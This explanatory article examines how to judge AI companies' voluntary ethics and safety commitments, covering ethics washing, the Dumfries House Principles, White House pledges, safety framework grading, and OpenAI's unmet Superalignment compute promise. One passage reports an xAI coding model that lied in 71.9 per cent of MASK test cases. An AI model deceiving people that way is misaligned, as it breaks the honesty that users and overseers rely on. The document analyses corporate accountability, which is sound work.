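# How to judge companies' stated commitments to ethics and AI safety

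## What firms promise about ethics and safety, and what ethics washing is

AI companies regularly publish ethical principles, sign pledges at international summits and adopt policies on testing their own systems for dangerous abilities. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and the customers, legislators, journalists and recruits who must decide how far to rely on them rarely see what happens inside the firms. When a firm advertises its ethics but does not act on them, critics call this ethics washing, a term modeled on greenwashing.

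### Five kinds of statement

Strictly defined, a commitment is a firm's public statement that it will or will not do something. Much of what firms publish as commitments does not meet this definition.

- A value names something the speaker holds important. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with national governments, voiced one in December 2026. Developers, he said in a statement printed in the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), have a responsibility to ensure that safety sets the pace of progress. The remark ranks safety above speed but leaves open what OpenAI will do when the two collide.
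- A principle is a general rule for building or using AI. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) quotes one from the Dumfries House Principles: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." It gives a direction without fixing anybody's share.
- A dated promise names an act and a day. According to LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (2026), developers agreed with a White House task force to launch internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December 2026. Internal controls and independent compliance committees are due a month later. Once the day has passed, anyone with access to the facts can say whether the teams exist. What happens to a firm without one is unknown.
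- An if-then promise ties an act to a condition, usually a threshold, meaning a level of capability or risk at which the firm owes a stated response. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set. A promise of this kind can lie dormant for years.
- An aspiration describes a result the firm hopes to help bring about. Under the last item of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies agree to support AI systems that can help with problems such as climate change and the early detection of cancer. A company could put one engineer on this or a thousand and claim either way to have kept its word.

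A document's title is a poor guide to whether a sentence in it is a promise or an aspiration. The White House list calls all eight of its items commitments, including the one that is an aspiration. A reader who mistakes an aspiration for a promise may accuse a firm of breaking its word when it has only fallen short of a hope. The same mistake can also favour the firm, which gains the trust due to a promise without having committed to any particular act.

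### How the pledges developed

Google published its AI Principles in June 2018, after employees protested against the company's work on a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. The document set out objectives and named uses of AI that Google would not pursue, including weapons. Many other firms, governments and non-profit bodies issued ethics documents around this time. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade recount in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (2025) that these documents drew on a common set of values, such as beneficence, justice and respect for persons.

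The White House commitments of 2023 shifted from values towards practices, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and reporting the results. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground.

That same year Anthropic and OpenAI published the first safety frameworks, which are policies stating which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish such frameworks too. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

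In the United States, major developers agreed in September 2026 to the White House Accord, which LaCasse calls the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and the deadlines described above followed in December. In Britain, by contrast, a process that also began in September produced general principles.

### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House, an estate in Scotland, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions between leaders, then ran confidential talks on a text and published ten principles on 4 December, the day of a reception at Buckingham Palace. Contributors included people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government, universities and civil society.

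Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) reproduces the ten headings. They describe AI as an engine of human progress, and prudence in building the most capable systems as common sense. Under the rules, AI must serve people and the environment, power should not go unaccountable, and humans must answer for the gravest decisions. The rules extend to the physical world, and systems should be safe, honest and transparent by design. The last three headings call for a fair division of benefits and burdens, fulfilling work, and wider access to education.

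The text under the headings is more specific. Thesis9, relying on a Politico report, describes a right of appeal to a human when AI contributes to the most consequential decisions in health, justice, education or security. Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom must stay with a human. The principles also tell developers to address "potential existential risks", according to ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026).

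Sources disagree about which firms, if any, have committed to the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, but Faisal reports that the five-page document has no list of signatories. The Ditchley Foundation refers to participants and contributors, which fits Faisal's account better. Osborne said in a statement that OpenAI welcomes the principles, which is weaker than adopting them. Until a firm declares in its own name that it will follow the principles, critics can hold it to a text it helped to write, but can hardly say it made a commitment.

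Thesis9 argues that they are still indirectly useful, because they give campaigners, journalists and regulators something concrete to quote back at a company. This works for the right of appeal, since a product that gave people no way to reach a human would plainly contradict it. It works badly for prudence, because a firm that halts a training run and a firm that continues with extra monitoring can both call themselves prudent. The rule on convictions and care has a further difficulty. Courts and hospitals make those decisions, so a developer could honour the rule mainly through the terms it sets for its customers.

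The drafters might reply that this is the wrong thing to ask of the document. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the Ditchley Foundation says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system, and that Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, praised the initiative for looking beyond regulation to the values people want to live by. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also welcomed the principles, but he told the BBC, in remarks relayed by Thesis9, that companies cannot go on acting as though they alone decide what happens, an objection that better drafting would not resolve.

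### Defining ethics washing

Biddle and colleagues searched an academic database in April 2024 and found only 20 English-language documents that used the term "ethics washing" or a variant in their titles, abstracts or keywords. Fifteen of them defined it. The definitions overlap but differ in detail, and all describe an organisation that sends a signal about ethics while having an intention or behaviour that is not sufficiently aligned with that signal.

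The signal can be an advertising campaign or the well-publicised hiring of ethics experts. Ethics washing requires such a signal, so a company that builds a harmful product but never claims to be ethical may be acting badly, but it is not ethics washing.

Writers differ more over what accompanies the signal. Some define ethics washing by the firm's behaviour, meaning that it lies, exaggerates or fails to do what its stated commitment requires. Others define it by motive, meaning that the firm talks about ethics to win good publicity or to keep regulators away. Parviainen, of Tampere University, links ethics washing in this second sense to large technology companies' efforts to combat new legislation.

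Biddle and colleagues define ethics washing by a firm's behaviour, as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that are sufficiently aligned with that signalling. They want to know how someone outside a firm can tell whether it is serious, and an outsider can observe conduct but not motives. Their leading case is an advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 to help put its AI Principles into effect, and dissolved nine days later after criticism of its membership. Outsiders can't establish whether Google's managers wanted advice or praise, but they could establish that the members were unpaid, that they were to meet four times a year, and that Google's engineers were free to ignore them.

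Researchers who study organisations distinguish symbolic measures, which change how a firm looks, from substantive measures, which change what it decides or does. They use the term "decoupling" for a gap between a formal policy and daily practice, or between practice and its intended result. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a qualitative study of technology workers responsible for bringing ethics into product development, found decoupling between policies, practices and outcomes.

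The definition compares a firm's conduct with its own stated commitments, and Biddle and colleagues stress that it presupposes no particular ethical theory. If a company advertises only that it obeys the law, it is judged only on whether it does. A company can therefore avoid the charge of ethics washing by promising very little, so avoiding the charge doesn't show that its conduct is good. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, sees another limit. He argues that a serious ethical response to AI must do more than challenge superficial labels, because criticism of AI can itself obscure people's own responsibility for the values these systems embody.

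### What is lost without intention

Suppose a firm publishes a safety policy solely to talk legislators out of a bill, then follows the policy to the letter. Parviainen's complaint would apply in full. Under the behavioural account, the firm is not ethics washing, because it does what it said it would. But if the bill would have required more than the policy does, the public has lost something that this account leaves out.

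A gap between what a firm says and what it does is, on its own, weak evidence of bad faith. The workers in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* were trying to establish new ethical practices and still met decoupling. Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues warn in *When There's no Fun in Funding* that governments' and firms' engagement with ethics may be superficial, careless or even manipulative, and that the ethicists involved may not be able to tell. Carelessness and manipulation can leave the same gap but call for different remedies. A careless firm may need better procedures, while a manipulative one may need a penalty.

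If-then promises are harder to judge, because until a model reaches the threshold, there is no conduct to compare with the promise. An observer can check whether the firm is preparing, for example by running the tests that would show a model had crossed the threshold. Beyond that, the observer can only ask whether the firm means what it wrote.

Biddle and colleagues set aside talk of intentions when assessing firms, though they do not call such talk illegitimate. That seems the right choice for a public verdict, provided nobody reads it as a finding about character. They also treat silence as a kind of conduct. They argue that a firm that advertises its ethics takes on an obligation to answer critical questions in good faith, and that failing to do so is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to suspect ethics washing.

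### How much alignment is enough

No large organisation lives up to everything it says, so a charge of ethics washing depends on what counts as "sufficiently" misaligned. Biddle and colleagues place that question outside the scope of their article, but they suggest in a footnote that a judgement should weigh at least the degree of misalignment and its consequences for society. A slight departure may be mere exaggeration. The charge is more apt when a firm overstates the rigour of its safety testing or its work against bias, because that can contribute to a false arrest or a deportation.

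A firm might promise an ethical review of every system before release, then review nineteen systems and skip the twentieth to meet a deadline. Measured by degree alone, it would have kept its promise 95 per cent of the time. Few people will mind if the skipped system recommends films, but the omission looks much worse if the system helps the police to identify suspects. The footnote assigns no weights to the two dimensions, so careful assessors could agree on every fact and still disagree about the label.

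Weighing consequences is also in slight tension with the claim to presuppose no ethical theory, because someone has to decide which harms are grave, and the firm being assessed may disagree. An assessor who accuses a firm of ethics washing should therefore identify the signal and the conduct, and say how large a gap between them would have been tolerable.

Several tests help to establish how wide the gap is:

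- Some possible conduct must count as breaking the promise, or the wording commits the firm to nothing.
- Money, staff and computing power should follow the promise.
- The people in charge of ethics and safety need the authority to stop or change a project.
- A promise is most informative when keeping it costs more than an insincere firm would pay.
- A rubric, which is a scoring scheme built from questions that evidence can answer, should allow observers to compare what firms have done.
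- Someone outside the firm must be able to check its claims.
- A court or regulator should be able to act when a safety statement turns out to be false or the firm breaks it.

Whether a partial, conditional or aspirational commitment has to pass the same tests as a complete one is a matter of dispute.

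## Whether the wording allows anyone to say the promise was broken

A firm can break a promise only if the wording rules something out. "We take safety seriously" rules out almost nothing, because a firm could halve its testing and still say it. Checking the wording is the easiest test of a commitment because it requires only the document. It also has to come first, because an observer who can't describe what would break the promise won't recognise a breach in the firm's budget or conduct.

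### Seven questions to ask of a promise

An outsider can tell whether a firm has kept a promise when the text settles the following:

- Who must act? A pledge by "the industry" binds no firm in particular, and a firm's pledge is easier to check if it names the officer or committee responsible.
- What must they do? "We will publish the results" describes an act. "We may consider publishing" leaves the firm free to do nothing.
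- Which systems does the promise cover? Developers release models in several sizes and modes, and a promise about "our most advanced model" may cover only one of them.
- What triggers the duty? It could be a release, a test result or an incident.
- By when must they act?
- What evidence would show that they had done so?
- Who may change or waive the promise, and do they have to announce it?

Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes two disputes from February 2026 over commitments with loosely worded triggers. In one, Google had promised in its safety framework to evaluate any model update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". It then updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. A Google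 spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that the company had carried out further safety evaluations. An improvement of that size is material on any ordinary reading, but the promise gives no figure and leaves it arguable whether a new mode of an old model is a model update.

The other dispute concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said that under OpenAI's framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were required only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. The commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler thought the wording was clear. Gallagher notes that no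 independent body exists to settle such a disagreement before a release.

### Two clauses of the White House commitments

The first of the 2023 White House commitments concerns red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses and the harm it could do. The third concerns the security of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. The White House published one version of both clauses in July, in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), and another in September, when eight more companies signed.

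| Question | Red-teaming | Model-weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Each company that signed, with help from independent experts | Each company that signed |
| What must they do? | Develop a "detailed" testing regime and give "significant attention" to five areas of risk | Limit access to staff who need it, set up a programme to detect insider threats, and keep the weights somewhere "appropriately secure" |
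| Which systems? | New models more powerful than the current best | Unreleased weights of the same models |
| What triggers the duty? | A major public release | No stated trigger; the duty appears to be continuous |
| By when? | No date | No date |
| What evidence? | Published testing procedures and results | None |
| Who may change it? | Nobody named; companies "intend" it to last until regulation replaces it | The same |

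A firm would plainly break the red-teaming clause if it released its best model yet without any outside testing. Lesser failures are hard to establish. The clause calls for significant attention to five areas, including weapons and a model's ability to copy itself, but two people working for a week might or might not meet that standard. In September, the White House limited the list to risks relevant to a model's capabilities and use, but didn't name anyone other than the firm to decide which risks are relevant. The clause also doesn't require a firm to finish testing before release, although the introduction to the July document describes testing that way. It doesn't require a firm to act on what testers find either, so a firm could learn that its model helps people make a pathogen and release the model anyway without breaking this promise.

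The scope rule narrows both clauses further. In July it limited them to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called this an important category to regulate but pointed out that systems only as capable as GPT-4 would fall outside it (CNAS, 2023). Suppose a firm releases a model that beats everything on the market, and a week later a rival releases its equal. The rule covers only the first model, because the frontier has moved by the time the second is released, although the second could do just as much harm. A firm that always stayed slightly behind the leader would therefore never have a model in scope.

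The September version compares a new model with the most advanced one the same company has produced. This covers the rival, whose new model is presumably more powerful than its last one. It still leaves out a smaller model trained to excel at chemistry, unless that model is also more powerful overall. Neither version includes a measure of overall power, so developers will usually decide for themselves whether their duties apply to a new model.

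The weight-security clause is stricter about access. Companies promise to limit access to people whose job requires it, so a single employee with needless access would put a firm in breach. The standard for detecting insider threats is weaker. Firms need only match the protection they give their own most valuable trade secrets, so a firm that guards all its secrets badly can guard its weights just as badly without breaking the promise. Outsiders would struggle to detect a breach of either part, because the clause doesn't require evidence and firms have good reasons not to publish their security arrangements. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched companies' public documents for signs of compliance. Companies did worst on weight security, which may reflect secrecy as much as neglect.

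The two versions of the text also make the pledge harder to assess. *Moving AI governance forward*, OpenAI's own copy of the pledge, has the July scope rule. To judge whether OpenAI had promised to red-team a particular model, an assessor would first have to decide which version applied.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the 2023 commitments lack "decidable criteria" for saying whether a company has done enough. To score companies, they divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For red-teaming, they asked whether a company tested internally, whether it tested externally and whether it covered the listed risks. Other indicators were as vague as the original text, such as whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and the researchers had to work out more specific criteria as they scored. Assessors who do this add content that the drafters left out, so a company with a poor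 score can object that it never promised so much. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would be enough to show it was met. They also recommend tailoring commitments to each company's role, because the 2023 commitments to secure model weights applied even to companies that largely do not develop models.

A red-teaming clause that answered all seven questions might read, "At least 30 days before the company releases any new model or mode, its head of safety will give two outside teams access for two weeks to test whether it helps people make biological weapons. The company will publish their reports on the day of release. Only the board may waive this, and it must publish its reasons within a week." Any journalist could tell whether the company had kept that promise, though it would still be a poor promise if two weeks were too short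 or biological weapons were the wrong risk to test for.

### Grading the text of safety frameworks

Only four companies had published safety frameworks when Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a way to grade them. Their rubric has seven criteria, each with a grade from A to F:

- Credibility is the likelihood that the framework would keep risks acceptable if the firm followed it.
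- Robustness is the allowance it makes for surprises and mistakes.
- Feasibility is how hard the commitments are to meet.
- Compliance is how likely the firm is to meet them.
- Empowerment is whether the staff who carry out the framework have the resources and independence to do so.
- Transparency is whether outsiders can understand the commitments and the reasons for them.
- External scrutiny is whether third parties review the framework and how the firm applies it.

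Twenty-one indicators make these criteria more concrete. Those under transparency come closest to the seven questions. Alaga and colleagues want wording precise enough that two readers will understand a developer's promises the same way, and enough detail for a third party to carry out the framework independently.

The paper grades only imaginary frameworks. For real ones, it suggests expert surveys, audits with access to confidential information, or Delphi studies, in which experts grade, discuss each other's reasons and then grade again. It acknowledges that graders might struggle to tell neighbouring grades apart, and that the criteria have no weights, so a framework could fail on credibility and robustness and still get five As. A vague framework can also score higher on feasibility than a demanding one, because its promises are easier to keep.

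In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. Their 65 weighted criteria, adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a firm identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. On each criterion, a framework earns 0 per cent if it doesn't mention the subject, 50 if it covers it but leaves important gaps, and 100 for exemplary treatment, with "we may" scoring lower than "we will".

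Anthropic came top with 34 per cent, for a version of its policy that it has since replaced, and OpenAI followed with 33. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, scored 24. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. A framework assembled from the best treatment of each criterion in any of the twelve would score 54, so most firms could do much better simply by copying their competitors. These were among the weakest points:

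- Nine of the twelve scored zero on committing to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, and none scored above 10.
- All scored below 25 on defining how much risk they would accept.
- The median was 6 for measures against losing control of an AI system.
- No company scored above 10 on numerical standards for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which attempts to bypass them may succeed.
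- All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

Two companies revised their frameworks while the researchers were at work, and each loosened the wording of some promises, making them harder to break. In February 2025, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain circumstances, but by August the wording was "we may notify". Google DeepMind had described one threshold as AI that substantially speeds up AI research, giving a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example, but the next version refers only to "historical rates". It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", so readers can no longer tell who is responsible. Neither company necessarily became less careful in practice, and the old terms may have been badly chosen. Without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't tell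 whether a company was correcting its wording or weakening its commitment.

Scores like these measure only the document. Meta scored a point higher than Google DeepMind because it made more explicit promises, but assessments that also consider research and published model reports put Google DeepMind ahead. A firm can score well with a clearly stated threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. The scores are also low partly because the standard is demanding, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. They accept that loose wording may suit a framework that a firm uses to learn how to manage risk. Loose wording is less suitable if the public is supposed to hold the firm to the framework.

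### The dispute over numerical thresholds

Critics of the frameworks want measurable thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), an expert assessment of nine companies, recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and it gives similar advice to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

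A commitment could set a numerical threshold for several things. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguish between risk thresholds, which are based on the likelihood and severity of harm, capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, and compute thresholds, which are based on the computing power used in training. Koessler and colleagues argue that capability thresholds can also help to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Developers have relied mainly on capability thresholds.

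Stelling and colleagues' example of a risk threshold is less than a 1 per cent chance of more than $500 million in economic damage per year. None of the twelve companies combined probability and severity like this. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but a reader can't tell whether the company would accept a one in a hundred chance of it or only one in a million. A firm that releases a model accepts some level of risk, whether or not it writes the level down. If it does write it down, others can challenge it and will notice if it rises.

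Anthropic (2026) gave the developers' side of the argument in February, when it announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version also weakened the company's pledge to pause. After more than two years of using preset capability levels, Anthropic had found them "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from them was low. But passing such tests doesn't show that a model would enable somebody to make a weapon. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, and the results were ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. The new policy therefore lists public goals, which Anthropic says are not hard commitments, and the company will grade its own progress toward them.

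Precise wording can also tie a company to the wrong measure. Anthropic's first policy named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the company says it later replaced them with tests it considered stronger, and concedes that on one reading of the policy it should also have amended the text. An observer who held Anthropic to the exact wording would have faulted it for a change that may have been an improvement.

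Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the policy, has another complaint about hard thresholds. Gallagher quotes him as saying the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result.

A case at xAI partly supports both camps. In August 2025 the company set a limit based on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. According to Gallagher, xAI was not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time, but a week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Because the company had published a number, outsiders could see the discrepancy and see that the dispute was now about which systems the limit covered. But a later model scored 49 per cent, and nobody has shown that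 a model at 49 per cent is appreciably safer than one at 51.

The developers' case is strongest for risk thresholds. Aviation and nuclear power built up their safety practices over decades, partly by learning from accidents. Advanced AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so a stated probability would mostly reflect the estimator's assumptions. The SaferAI scores lend this some support, since even the best available passages on analysing risk would earn only 39 per cent, against 75 for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that adequate methods of analysis may not exist yet.

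The case for omitting numbers is much weaker when they describe a firm's own procedures. A developer can already count how often it retests its models, how many outside teams get access and how many of a given set of attacks defeat its safeguards. Naver, a South Korean company, specifies evaluations every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Seven of the twelve frameworks contain no commitment to a regular schedule, and uncertainty about biological weapons doesn't explain that omission.

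Karnofsky's complaint is more about what a firm would lose by crossing a threshold than about how precisely the threshold is defined. That potential loss puts pressure on the firm to find that its model falls below the threshold. A vague threshold leaves the pressure in place and makes it easier to give in to.

A promise can still bind a company when its tests are inconclusive. Anthropic says that when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a capability threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A company could promise in advance to apply such safeguards unless its tests rule the capability out. People would still argue over what it takes to rule a capability out, but the company would have to produce the evidence, and a lack of evidence would count against it.

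How much a wrong measure matters depends largely on how the firm can replace it. Anthropic at one point committed to re-evaluating its capability thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards, which created a regular occasion to correct mistakes. But the power to revise a promise can also weaken it. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always change its policy, and that the text had long included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He concedes that readers could easily have thought the policy was more binding. A precise threshold does little to constrain a firm that can rewrite it the week before a model crosses it, so critics who ask for numbers should also ask for a notice period and published reasons.

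## Whether money, staff and computing power follow the promise

A company can make a precise safety promise without giving anyone the means to keep it. Testing each new model for biological risks takes biologists, computers to run the tests and several weeks before release. If the company's plans include none of these, an outsider has reason to doubt the promise before the company breaks it.

### Plans that firms announce and never carry out

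The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why an organisation might adopt a policy it has little use for. Funders, regulators and the public expect a respectable organisation to have certain departments, job titles and procedures, and trust it more for having them, whether or not they improve its work. Meyer and Rowan described such structures as myth and ceremony. Applying the rules strictly could disrupt the real work, so the organisation keeps them on paper, lets staff carry on as before and avoids looking closely at the results. This is the original meaning of decoupling. An AI company might appoint a head of responsible AI because its competitors have one and large customers ask about it, then never give her a budget.

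James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied decoupling in executive pay. *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994) followed 570 of the largest American corporations over nearly two decades. Shareholders wanted chief executives' pay to depend on long-term results, and many boards adopted plans to do this. A substantial number then used the plans little or not at all, especially where the chief executive was powerful or the company had been doing badly. *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), by the same researchers, found that share prices tended to rise when a company adopted such a plan, even if it never put the plan into effect.

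Their *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001) deals with share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares. Here, too, companies were more likely to announce a programme and not carry it out when executives had power over the board. They were also more likely to do so if they had experience of decoupling or ties to other firms that had done it. But few companies announced a buyback and then bought nothing. Clifford Stephens and Michael Weisbach examined 450 programmes from 1981 to 1990 in *Actual Share Reacquisitions in Open-Market Repurchase Programs* (1998). Within three years, companies had bought on average between 74 and 82 per cent of the shares they had announced.

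These studies suggest that an AI company's announcement is most likely to be empty when the people who would give up the resource also decide whether to hand it over. A product team may lose out if safety researchers get the chips it wanted, just as a chief executive whose pay depends on results may lose out if the board carries out its plan. The studies don't show how often AI companies fail to follow through. Researchers could count shares and awards because companies report them, but few comparable records exist for safety research.

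A company may provide all the money, staff and computing power it promised and still achieve little. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell describe organisations that carry out a policy in full even though the activity has no clear connection to the policy's goal. They call this means–ends decoupling and think that demands for accountability encourage it, because organisations respond by doing more of what they can document. For example, an AI company could spend millions running an easy safety test on every version of its model, and publish records of the spending, without learning anything about whether the model is dangerous.

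An allocation is symbolic if the promised money, staff or chips never reach the work, and substantive only if they arrive and make a difference. Spending figures alone can be enough to identify a plan that a company has shelved, but they are much less useful for identifying one that it carries out without effect.

### Five questions about a promised resource

Most promises of resources take the form of a share, such as a tenth of the staff or a fifth of the computing power. To find out what such a promise is worth, an outsider needs to know:

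- What counts toward it? This is the numerator. "Safety" might mean research on controlling future systems, or it might include spam filters and the legal department.
- What is it a share of? The denominator could be the research budget, the whole company's spending or whatever the company owned on the day of the announcement.
- Over what period? A company that promises 20 per cent over four years may deliver all of it in the last month.
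- Who controls the resource? A team with its own chips can plan a year of experiments. A team that must ask for them each time depends on whoever answers.
- Did it arrive? The announcement can't settle this, and neither can a budget. The evidence has to show use, such as computing logs, payroll records or completed grants.

Each question has an easy way to go wrong, and OpenAI's best-known promise of resources ran into trouble on all five.

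### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI also promised a share of its compute, meaning the chips that train and run AI systems and the time available on them, but it worded the promise in two ways. The opening paragraph dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". A later passage spreads the same 20 per cent "over the next four years" and devotes it to superintelligence alignment, the general problem of making superintelligent systems follow human intentions.

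Readers of the opening would naturally take "this effort" to mean the new team. In the later passage, OpenAI calls the team its chief bet but expects many others to contribute, so it could count their work too. The denominator seems clearer, because "to date" limits it to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Yet many readers missed this limit. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating a fifth of the compute it had secured over the next four years, which seems to include future purchases. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, described the team as armed with 20 per cent of OpenAI's compute.

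OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, days after Sutskever's departure and Leike's resignation. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it had never received close to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team received its share through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. It could ask for more compute between budgets, but the sources said senior managers routinely refused. They also said that after Sutskever stopped working there in November 2023, nobody on the team had the standing to argue successfully for more.

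One of Kahn's sources said that the company had never given the team a clear way to calculate the 20 per cent. It could have meant 20 per cent in each of four years, or 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. Without a clear schedule, a team can't tell its managers that they are late in providing the compute.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. One disagreed with the others about timing, saying that the shortage of compute went back to the team's earliest days, before the boardroom conflict of November 2023. But they agreed that the shortage existed, and Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OODA Loop, a technology news site, relayed a similar account from a member of the team, who said that OpenAI often denied requests for even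 a fraction of the promised amount. That person may have been one of Kahn's sources, so the account may not be independent evidence. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

Two months later, a group of American senators asked OpenAI whether it planned to honour the commitment. In their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, they asked the company to describe its steps if it did, and to give the actual percentage of compute going to safety if it did not, so OpenAI could avoid the request for a figure by answering yes. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold its promise to devote 20 per cent of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI added in its letter that the commitment had always applied to safety efforts across the company, "not just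 to a specific team".

In the original announcement, OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, which partly supports that reply. But the announcement doesn't support widening the promise from superintelligence alignment to safety in general. In 2023, OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer and to address misuse, bias and disinformation. If those efforts count toward the promised fifth, OpenAI could meet part of the promise with compute it was already using when it made the promise.

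Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the company-wide version of the promise on social media in August 2024, giving the figure as "at least 20%". Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reported this minimum as a maximum, "up to 20%".

There is strong evidence that the Superalignment team did not get a fifth of the compute. It is harder to say whether OpenAI has broken its word, because on the most lenient reading of its promise it has until July 2027 to deliver. It is unknown whether OpenAI has devoted that much compute to safety across the company, and only its computing records could show this.

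### How a fixed fifth shrinks

The words "to date" matter because AI companies expand so quickly. Suppose a company sets aside a fifth of its present computing capacity for safety and never adds to it, while its total capacity triples every year. The safety share falls to 6.7 per cent after one year, 2.2 per cent after two and 0.7 per cent after three, even though the company hasn't taken back any of the capacity it set aside.

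Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, reported in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 per cent of the capacity in 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 and a smaller share the year before, which means that the company's use grew faster than the world's expanding supply.

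The different readings of the pledge lead to very different totals. If a company has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples its capacity each year, it has 4,000 units over four years.

| Reading of "20%" | Units for safety over four years | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of each year's capacity | 800 | 20% |
| A fifth of the first year's capacity, every year | 80 | 2% |
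| A twentieth of the first year's capacity, every year | 20 | 0.5% |

Safety researchers would get 40 times as much compute under the most generous of the three readings as under the least generous, and journalists could describe any of the three as a fifth of the company's compute.

A fixed allowance of computing power gives safety researchers the same capacity however much the rest of the company has, and a small team might struggle to use more. But safety researchers often need to experiment on models close to the newest ones, and those models grow with the company's capacity, so a fixed allowance supports fewer experiments each year. A company can avoid this by promising a percentage of the compute it uses each quarter and publishing the amount when the quarter ends.

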